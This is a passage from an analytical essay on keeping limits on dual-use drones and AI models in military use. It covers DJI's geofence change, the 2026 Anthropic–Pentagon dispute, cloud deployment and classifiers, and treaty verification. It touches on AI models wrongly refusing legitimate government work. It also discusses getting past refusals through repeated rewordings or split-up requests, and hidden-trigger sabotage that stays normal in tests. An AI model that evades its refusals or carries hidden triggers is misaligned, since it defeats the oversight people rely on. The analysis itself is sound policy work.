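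DJI has since replaced enforcement with warnings, which a pilot can ignore. It began with Britain and nine other European countries in January 2024 (DJI, 2024), followed by the United States on 13 January 2025. American pilots made the change by connecting their flight app to the internet and clicking "Update" (DJI, 2025). In November 2025, DJI extended the change to all remaining international markets.

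In a post defending the change, DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone goes, and that in over ten years they had not required geofencing. They had preferred measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. The old zones also didn't always match the official American map. A pilot with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to wait while DJI staff reviewed a separate request.

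DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, told The Verge that a routine roof inspection could need both approvals, because about half of America's urban area lies in controlled airspace. DroneXL (2025), reporting the interview, also quotes him saying that the geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor". A colleague recalled a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to get permission.

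Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, disagreed, writing that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation significantly safer, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Engadget added that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones lighter than 250 g. ASSURE, a group of American universities that studies drones, thinks the change raises the risk of flights into protected airspace. A study at Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it imposed strict restrictions, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, which is evidence against using a geofence that only warns pilots.

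There is little good evidence about the effect of DJI's change from geofences to advisories. The collision that critics cite, in which a DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025, happened four days before DJI made the change in the United States. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, adds that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the temporary no-fly areas, so a geofence might have made no difference. The FAA received 601 reports of drones near airports from April to June 2026 and 617 in the same months of 2025, according to Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*. Both periods came after the change, so comparing them can't show its effect. DJI says there is no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but its post gives no figures.

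DJI's case is reasonable for pilots whom the law can reach. The FAA can fine an operator up to $75,000 per violation, which should deter a survey company. It has no power over an army flying over an enemy's hospital, so removing a technical limit in war leaves much less to restrain the operator.

### Commercial drones at war

By spring 2022, Ukrainians were using DJI's civilian drones to track Russian convoys, and Russian forces in Ukraine were using them for surveillance, according to Fortune (2022). In March the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked DJI to block the drones in Ukraine that people had bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon.

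DJI replied that it couldn't deactivate individual drones, as the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia* reports. It offered to geofence the whole country if the government formally asked. DJI's letter, which DroneXL (2022) printed along with Ukraine's, said the fence would cover all its drones in Ukraine, "no matter who is flying them", but would not reach a drone whose user stayed offline. Because a limit based on location applies to both sides, and one delivered by update mainly restrains users who cooperate, the fence would have grounded Ukraine's own scout drones while any Russian unit that skipped the update could keep flying.

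The letters also concerned AeroScope, a DJI system that lets third parties locate a drone and its pilot. It was meant to help the authorities find reckless pilots, but Ukraine said that Russian forces were using it to find Ukrainian pilots. DJI answered that nobody could turn off the broadcast, and that this was one more reason not to use its drones for military missions. The same feature that protected people near airports in civilian use had become a danger to drone pilots in the war.

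Soldiers who can't change a setting can sometimes replace the part that contains it. Wartime workshops have fitted commercial airframes with different radios, different flight software and munitions. Replacing the software removes every limit in it, including any the new owner might have wanted to keep. If the army replaces the example drone's software, the drone still needs 51 m to stop, but nothing on board calculates that distance any more.

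### Civilian rules that exclude the army

Some limits disappear without anyone changing the drone, because the law that imposes them doesn't apply to armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company uses them. The legislators' reasons, given in the Act's *Recital 24*, are that defence policy has its own place in the EU treaties and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force.

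Because of the word "exclusively", a product made for both civilian and military markets stays within the Act, but the army's own use of it remains exempt. National security can also be hard to separate from public security, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars. A drone that watches a border might serve both.

International law governs what an army may attack, but it has few rules on training data, logs or software updates. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. This is somewhat overstated, since Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's staff. But the Pentagon wrote that directive and can waive parts of it.

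Civil aviation authorities have their own approval process, which isn't finished for neural networks. Since 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. It is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The EUROCAE working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a companion report on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) due in mid-2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put a third version of its AI guidance out for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, the agency's category for the most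 independent systems.

Even a finished certificate wouldn't show that a network works in combat. A research project for EASA (2024) looked at whether the data represent the conditions of use, whether a network's accuracy generalises to new cases, and whether it is robust. The answers all depend on the operating envelope that the applicant declares. Suppose the drone's distance estimate is off by more than 5 m in one image out of 10,000 in ordinary weather, and in one out of 50 when there is smoke. If a fifth of the army's images contain smoke, the overall rate is

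$$0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.00408,$$

about 41 times the certified rate. The certificate was accurate for the survey company, which doesn't fly through smoke.

Retraining may not fix this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. Continued tuning for those conditions can make it perform worse in tropical places that were in its training data, and nobody finds out until it is used in combat there.

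Some of the civilian evidence still applies in military use. A proof about the zone check's code holds for any owner who runs the same code on the same kind of processor. Military drones also have to cross civilian airspace to reach a war zone, which is presumably one reason EUROCAE has signed a cooperation arrangement with NATO's directorate for armament and aerospace.

### Limits that an enemy knows about

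A civil regulator generally wants limits to be public. Pilots can obey a map they can see, which is partly why DJI switched to official FAA data. Outsiders can also spot mistakes, such as a hospital missing from the map. If the survey company's drone has a secret limit, its pilot may be surprised when the drone stops in mid-air.

An army worries that an enemy could exploit the same map. A circle of radius 300 m covers 28 hectares, while the hospital and its grounds might take up three. If the drones never enter the circle, the enemy can park rocket launchers in the other 25 hectares. If the enemy also knows how the override works, it can make the drones hover by feeding them false positions at the edge of the circle, then shoot them.

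Some limits are public even if the army tries to keep them secret. Hospitals display a red cross or red crescent so that attackers will recognise them, and the laws of war forbid attacks on them. An enemy can also learn a secret limit by watching a few drones stop at the same line. Cryptographers have long followed a rule from the nineteenth-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

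The army could apply the same idea by publishing the rule about hospitals and keeping the details secret, such as how large a jump in position makes the drone treat its satellite receiver as unreliable. The monitor could also choose a new braking point for each approach, between 51 m and 101 m from the zone. The proof would still hold, because the drone would never brake later than it has to. The enemy couldn't predict where the drone would stop, but it would stop an average of 25 m farther from the zone than necessary.

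This does nothing about the rocket launchers inside the circle. The army could shrink the circle or let an officer authorise exceptions, but either would weaken the promise. A simple rule seems bound to have this drawback, which is arguably acceptable near a hospital. It is harder to defend if the army draws similar circles around every school and water tower, since an enemy could then shelter almost anywhere in a town.

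### Assurance and the decision to field a weapon

Proof that an autonomous system stays within its limits is itself dual use. It lets an insurer cover a survey company that uses the system, and it also gives a Pentagon official a reason to approve an armed version.

Many people in defence regard this as the purpose. They argue that a weapon that stays within its limits is better for everyone than one that doesn't, and that an army that can trust its weapons will use the more careful ones. The Pentagon defends its Responsible AI programme with this argument, and Oktenli uses it to defend his permission checks.

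Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that military programmes will absorb civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure, and that researchers don't always know when their work ends up in weapons. AI Now's call for a moratorium suggests a further objection. If a lack of evidence is the main obstacle to deploying a weapon, engineers who supply evidence about its boundary remove that obstacle, even if nobody has shown that the weapon can recognise a civilian.

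Making each mission safer can also increase total harm if commanders then order more missions. Suppose the drone enters the hospital zone on one mission in 100, so a commander allows only ten missions nearby. The expected number of intrusions is 0.1. If a monitor cuts the risk to one in 1,000 and the commander, now confident, orders 500 missions, the expected number rises to 0.5.

Whether that is worse depends on what the other 490 missions replace. The patients are probably better off if the army would otherwise have shelled the area with inaccurate artillery, but worse off if it would have left the area alone. Verification cannot answer this question because it is about how commanders behave.

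The war in Ukraine is some evidence against withholding assurance. Both sides sent civilian drones into combat without waiting for anyone to certify them, so a desperate army will use what it has. Refusing to verify its weapons would mostly make them less safe. The case for withholding assurance is stronger in peacetime, because a directive that requires evidence can delay a weapon until somebody supplies it. Engineers can reduce the harm by stating exactly what they have proved, rather than leaving that to a sales department, as happened with the VIPER brochures.

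### Export controls and civilian AI models

Governments also try to stop civilian technology from reaching foreign armies by requiring a licence to export it. About 40 states coordinate their lists of controlled goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its entry on drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight covers those that can stay up for an hour, and those that can stay up for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 km/h.

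These thresholds measure what a drone can do, not whether it has a geofence or a monitor, so a maker gets no easier treatment for adding either. Improving a drone's performance in high wind lets its hospital guarantee hold in more weather, but could also bring the drone under export controls.

American import policy has a similar difficulty. In summer 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed banning further sales of previously approved drones with features that the government associates with military use. Engadget's *The FCC wants to ban drones with LiDAR that it previously approved* lists thermal cameras, swarming and LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. DJI called the plan a "total reversal". Officials have a point, since a thermal camera that finds lost hikers also finds soldiers. But LiDAR also helps drones avoid obstacles, so banning it would remove a safety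 feature.

AI models are harder to control than drones because a copy costs almost nothing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI. Their list of military systems includes Defense Llama, an American product, and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, both adapted from Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta published. A supplier can forbid military use by contract, but a contract does little to stop a foreign army that already has the weights.

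Supporters of controls therefore focus on things that are hard to copy, such as advanced chips. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to extend the controls to software and algorithms. The researchers fear bans on publication and limits on researchers' travel. They think uncertainty about what AI can do in war will push officials to overregulate.

They would rather regulate systems by their behavior. A military system would get closer oversight if it both depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. The origin of the model wouldn't matter. On the army's drone, a civilian network that finds landing sites would escape the extra checks, but it would need them once somebody retrained it to pick out trucks to attack. This is a better test than a list of features, although a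 regulator could apply it only if the army revealed how it used the network.

### Making a limit hard to remove

If the maker wants the hospital zone to outlast the sale, it can make the limit harder to remove, at some cost.

The manufacturer could sell separate builds, so that the civilian drone contains no code for releasing weapons and the army's version keeps the monitor in a part that its technicians have no reason to open. This would require more testing. If every update needs 2,995 trials without a failure to support a reliability of 0.999, two versions that differ in relevant ways need 5,990 in total. The approach also depends on the army buying the military version, when it could instead buy the civilian drone in a shop and attach its own release mechanism.

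With *signed configurations*, the maker uses a secret key to sign each map of forbidden zones. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The drone rejects any map altered after signing. It also rejects any map with a lower version number than the installed one, so a user can't go back to an old map that lacks a recently opened hospital.

This prevents casual editing, but every legitimate change must now go through whoever holds the secret key, which brings back the delays that rescuers using DJI drones complained about. If the key leaks, anyone can sign a map. The maker must also decide how long a map stays valid on a drone that is offline. If maps expire after a week, a unit that loses its connection for eight days has no usable drones, but if they never expire, a drone's map may not show a new hospital.

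*Hardware locks* go further. A factory can burn the public key into a chip so that no software can replace it, or wire the release mechanism so that it has no power until the monitor sends a signal. But then nobody can correct a mistake remotely. A maker that burned in the hospital's coordinates would have to recall every drone if the hospital moved, so it is better to lock in the key and leave the map changeable. Locks also make it harder for soldiers to repair a damaged drone with parts from another.

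All of these methods are weak against an owner who can replace parts in a workshop. If a new flight controller costs $200 and takes an hour to fit, removing the limit from one drone takes roughly that much money and time. The methods are still much better than a limit that a software update can remove, because they would stop a hurried unit, a careless technician or an intruder who has only remote access. Hardware could also sign a statement of which software it is running, which would reveal a change without preventing it.

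The army also wants such locks, so that an enemy can't use captured drones against it. But it won't want to depend on a company's signature during a war, especially if the company is foreign or might go bankrupt. If the army holds the secret key instead, the lock restrains its soldiers but not its headquarters, which can sign a new map.

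## Whether the supplier or the military holds the limit

A drone maker and an army can settle in their contract who holds a secret key. In 2026 the US military and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, failed to agree on a similar question, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

### The January memo and the two refused uses

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its terms for AI companies in a 9 January memo from Hegseth, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The memo required officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, gives the deadline as 180 days. The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according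 to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department wanted it on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been in its terms for military users, including when the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

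On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it, and this inconsistency later counted against the government in court.

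Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department issued formal designations under two different statutes, so Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

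On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system. The government had justified its action in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. An appeal was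 likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The D.C. court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised. The majority read the statute as applying to a company's actions regardless of motive, so the department did not have to show bad intent, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.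 At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

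The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had already planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

The two courts also described the limits differently. The California judge found that the usage policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what the department did with Claude. The D.C. majority relied on Anthropic's admission that restrictions it builds into Claude prevent some tasks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic can train a model before delivery to refuse certain requests but can't change that model afterwards.

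### The arguments on each side

The department argues that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to the public for how it fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A crew with a missile one minute away would not have time to call. A ban using the common definition of an autonomous weapon would also cover the Phalanx gun.

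Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how "these particular models behave", including their failure modes. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. In Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he says they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

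On surveillance, Amodei was more concerned about misuse. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not be enough.

The reliability argument is strong, because a maker usually knows more about a model's failures than its customer does. But testers can measure reliability, so this is a better argument for a limit that ends once the evidence is good enough than for a permanent one. The surveillance argument doesn't weaken as models improve, since a more capable model could do more harm. The department's argument about command is strongest during an operation. It is weaker for decisions about whether to watch the country's own citizens, which commanders rarely have to make within seconds.

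An early article in Lawfare argued that the designation exceeded the statute, but granted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability. An army that plans around a model has good reason to worry that the next version will refuse the same work. It can respond by choosing another supplier, which the California judge said the department was free to do.

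### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department. Its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this wording from principles that OpenAI published on 8 July. To enforce the limits, OpenAI said it would keep its models in cloud data centres, not on weapons, and run programs called classifiers to look for forbidden requests.

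These limits resemble the ones Anthropic refused to drop, but Transformer considers them weak. OpenAI promises a human in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the department can rewrite it, so the clause may add little to what the department already forbids itself. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company.

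OpenAI's position on who should decide is closer to the department's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions. Under the July principles, companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

If OpenAI's classifiers work as the company describes, they would give OpenAI a technical control that Anthropic lacked. The military version of Claude has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

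### What a contract, a refusal and a supplier's staff can prevent

Suppose a software company sells the army a planning model for the example drone under a contract that forbids strikes without human approval. The clause doesn't physically prevent such strikes. If the company can't see the army's prompts, it will probably learn of a breach only from an insider, a contractor or a journalist. A record linking every strike to the officer who approved it would be good evidence of compliance, but the army would hold that record and probably classify it.

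The clause still has some value because military lawyers can cite it to stop a plan, and the company can refuse to renew the contract if it discovers a breach. But to discover a breach, the company has to be able to ask questions. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He later said that an executive had made a comment to a software contractor. The record does not show what the concern was, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. If a department treats such questions as hostile, suppliers will find it much harder to check whether it is keeping to the contract.

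A refusal that the company trains into the model blocks requests even when the company can't see them. The buyer can check for refusals before accepting the model. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision.

Refusals are a weak barrier against a determined user, however. Suppose testers send 300 forbidden requests and the model refuses them all. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 1 per cent of such requests might still succeed. At that rate, a user who tries 500 different wordings has a

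$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The user could also divide the job into harmless-looking parts, as the planners did in the simulation of "Facility X".

Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A hidden refusal would be more serious. Like the sabotaged digit-reading networks, a model can behave normally in tests and fail when a particular trigger appears. Michael's fear of a manipulated model is therefore technically plausible, but the same danger exists with every supplier whose model the department can't inspect. The government also offered no evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage.

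A supplier could also place its own security-cleared staff beside the military users, where they might catch misuse that no program would recognise. If these staff could stop the model, they would hold the veto that Hegseth objects to. Without that power they couldn't directly prevent misuse, and secrecy rules may forbid them to tell their employer what they saw. They would also see only a sample of the requests. One person reading a request every minute for eight hours would get through 480, about 1 per cent of the traffic from a headquarters that sends 50,000 a day. Signed reports from such staff would be better evidence than a contract clause alone, provided the military didn't choose which requests they saw.

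### Keeping the model off the weapon

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment prevents its models from running autonomous weapons. A weapon that makes its own decisions in battle needs the model on board, the company says, because an enemy can cut the weapon's connection to a data centre.

To test this, suppose the army keeps a large model in a data centre and puts only a small vehicle-recognition network on the example drone. The large model reads the latest intelligence, selects a truck, and sends the drone a description and a last known position. The message is under a kilobyte, so even a poor radio link can deliver it in a second or two. The enemy then jams the link. Five minutes and 6 km later, the drone finds a truck that matches the description and strikes it.

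Nobody approved the target, so the model and the drone together selected and engaged it without further human intervention. They formed an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, even though the large model never left the data centre, so the claim is false as a general rule.

According to Transformer, drones in Ukraine often divide the work in a similar way, with a cheap computer on the drone making split-second judgements about what the camera sees and the cloud handling the rest. Anthropic also rejected OpenAI's premise. In an Atlantic article about Anthropic's position, Ross Andersen called the distinction between the cloud and the weapon "less a wall and more of a gradient".

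Cloud-only deployment rules out designs in which the large model has to react without a connection during the last seconds of an attack. But this can also make the weapon worse at avoiding civilians. If a targeted truck turns out to be full of refugees, the large model might have recognised them, while the small network on the drone may be able to recognise only the truck.

Keeping the model in the cloud may make misuse easier to detect, depending on who runs the data centre. If the supplier runs it, the supplier can log requests and cut off a user. If the government or its contractor does, the supplier may see nothing, as with Claude. Even a supplier who sees every request may not know what happens to the answer. An officer might ask the model to rank twelve vehicles by military value and study the list before deciding anything. A program might send the same request and pass the top result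 straight to a drone. A classifier receives identical text in both cases, so it must allow both or block both. Transformer quotes a source of The Verge's who similarly objects that classifiers can't confirm whether a human reviewed a decision to attack.

A permission check in front of the drone's release mechanism would be more effective, because it could require an officer's signed approval for each target wherever the model runs. The evidence would then be the installed check and its records, both of which the army controls.

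### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The US military has long accepted technical limits on some of its own weapons. Many American nuclear weapons contain a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, partly because an ally or a rogue officer might seize one. The people who handle the weapon receive the code through the chain of command only after the president has authorised the weapon's use.

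The lock physically stops its operator, which a contract clause can't do. It also satisfies the department's demand that no private company hold a veto, because the firms and laboratories that build the weapon don't decide when to release the code. Hegseth's argument is therefore compatible with very strict technical limits, as long as the military or the president controls them.

The lock works well partly because it protects one device against one action. Its designers could bury it deep in the weapon and make it disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses. A general AI model has thousands of uses, so a lock on it would have to distinguish a target list from a supply list. An army could more easily put such a lock on a drone's release mechanism than on the model.

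A code also shows only that someone with authority approved the action. It can't show that the target is lawful, and it doesn't restrain the person who holds the code. A similar lock on an AI model would not prevent mass surveillance that the president had ordered.

The lock also depends on the key-holder's discipline. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, claimed that into the 1970s the Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. For decades the Navy's submarine missiles had no such locks, in part because a submarine might be unable to receive a code during a war. An armed drone under jamming would have the same problem.

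### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

If the president or the department holds the key, a limit on them has to come from elsewhere, most obviously a statute. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a new law would narrow what the military may do with every supplier's model at once, and the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

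The Senate Armed Services Committee put such limits into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would also require autonomous systems to:

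- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft would make the senior review in Directive 3000.09 a legal requirement and create a repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive adversaries, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

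The records of target choices could matter most for proof. An investigator could use them to find out whether an officer had seen a target before the drone attacked it. A contract with no right of inspection would not make that possible. But records kept by the military help only if someone outside the chain of command can read them.

The draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, though the features the draft lists make the phrase more specific. Its text on domestic surveillance, the other limit Anthropic insisted on, is less specific than rival Democratic proposals.

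The draft is firmer about nuclear weapons and would categorically forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill on 2 June. An officer with the right code could therefore act on a target list that an AI model had drawn up.

The committee's approval did not make any of this law, because both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but argued that important gaps in civilian protection remained. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

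## Whether compliance can be shown to a rival state

The targeting records in the Senate's draft would stay with the US military. An enemy government couldn't read them and would have little reason to believe them if it could. Suppose the hospital in the drone example belongs to such a government, and the army has promised it that no drone will release a munition without an officer's approval. The government assumes that the army may be lying, and the army won't let it see the drone's design, so it needs evidence that would hold up even if the army were trying to deceive it.

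States don't always insist on evidence that a rival is complying. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. They expect a ban on autonomous weapons to need stronger measures, because a state that cheated could gain a real military advantage. The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

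### Neutrons from missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, and the first stages of the two missiles looked alike. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed.

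This was good evidence for a distrustful audience. The inspectors took the reading from outside the missile, so they didn't have to rely on Soviet records or see how the warheads worked. To fool the detector, the Soviet Union would have had to change the nuclear material inside. Arms control has also relied on other physical signs, such as missile silos in satellite photographs and centrifuge halls for enriching uranium.

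An autonomous mode may leave no physical sign. Suppose an army's drone has a setting called "approval required". When the drone finds a truck, it sends a picture to an officer and waits if the setting is on, and attacks if it is off. The airframe, camera, munition and chip are the same in both cases, so an inspector with a detector would measure no difference. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

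Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for people. But armed forces already depend on remotely piloted drones and are unlikely to give them up. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a state would struggle to hide the large trials that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. This is less reassuring for a small drone, since a test flight with its autonomous mode off looks much like one with it on.

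### Sealed records of each engagement

Since inspectors can't rule out a hidden setting, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking individual attacks afterwards. For the example drone, their scheme would work like this:

1. The officer's console saves the video the officer saw, a view of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the officer and the responsible commander.
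2. A device attached to the console computes a fingerprint of this record, as EBL-Core does with a request, and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
3. The console sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the munition leaves.
4. The army keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes are working.
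5. If there is enough evidence to suspect that the drone acted alone, the organisation asks for the record of that attack and checks it against the stored fingerprint.

The scheme would show that the army hasn't altered the record since the attack and that a command from a registered console came before the shot. The army could reveal selected details of one attack while keeping the rest of its operations secret.

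But a fingerprint can't show that the record was true when the console made it. The army could have a program issue the command and feed the console artificial video of an officer's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and artificial video is much easier to make now than it was in 2013. An accurate record can also mislead. If an officer approves 200 attacks in a shift after looking at each for two seconds, the records will correctly show that a human commanded every attack, even though the officer used judgement in hardly any of them.

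Clock errors can also make it unclear whether the command came before the shot. Suppose each box's clock may be wrong by 0.2 s, and the drone's box records a shot 0.3 s after the command. The true gap is then anywhere from $-0.1$ to $0.7$ s, so the shot may have come first. A very long gap makes it harder to link the attack to the approval. If jamming cuts the link after the approval and the drone strikes five minutes later, the records show an approval followed by an attack, but the console's record can't show that the drone hit the truck the officer chose. The data on the drone might show this, unless the drone carries its explosive into the target and destroys its own glass box.

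The treaty organisation would open a record only when it already had grounds for suspicion, so it might never examine an autonomous attack that looked ordinary. Checking some records at random would help. If an army makes 2,000 attacks, 20 of them autonomous, and checking an autonomous attack always exposes it, then 50 random checks have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 150 checks the chance rises to 79 per cent. But the checks would cover only registered weapons, and an army that meant to cheat would probably use unregistered ones.

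### Evidence from recovered drones

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it. Kallenborn (2025) uses this case in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* to argue that investigators should focus on what weapons did in combat rather than on what states build.

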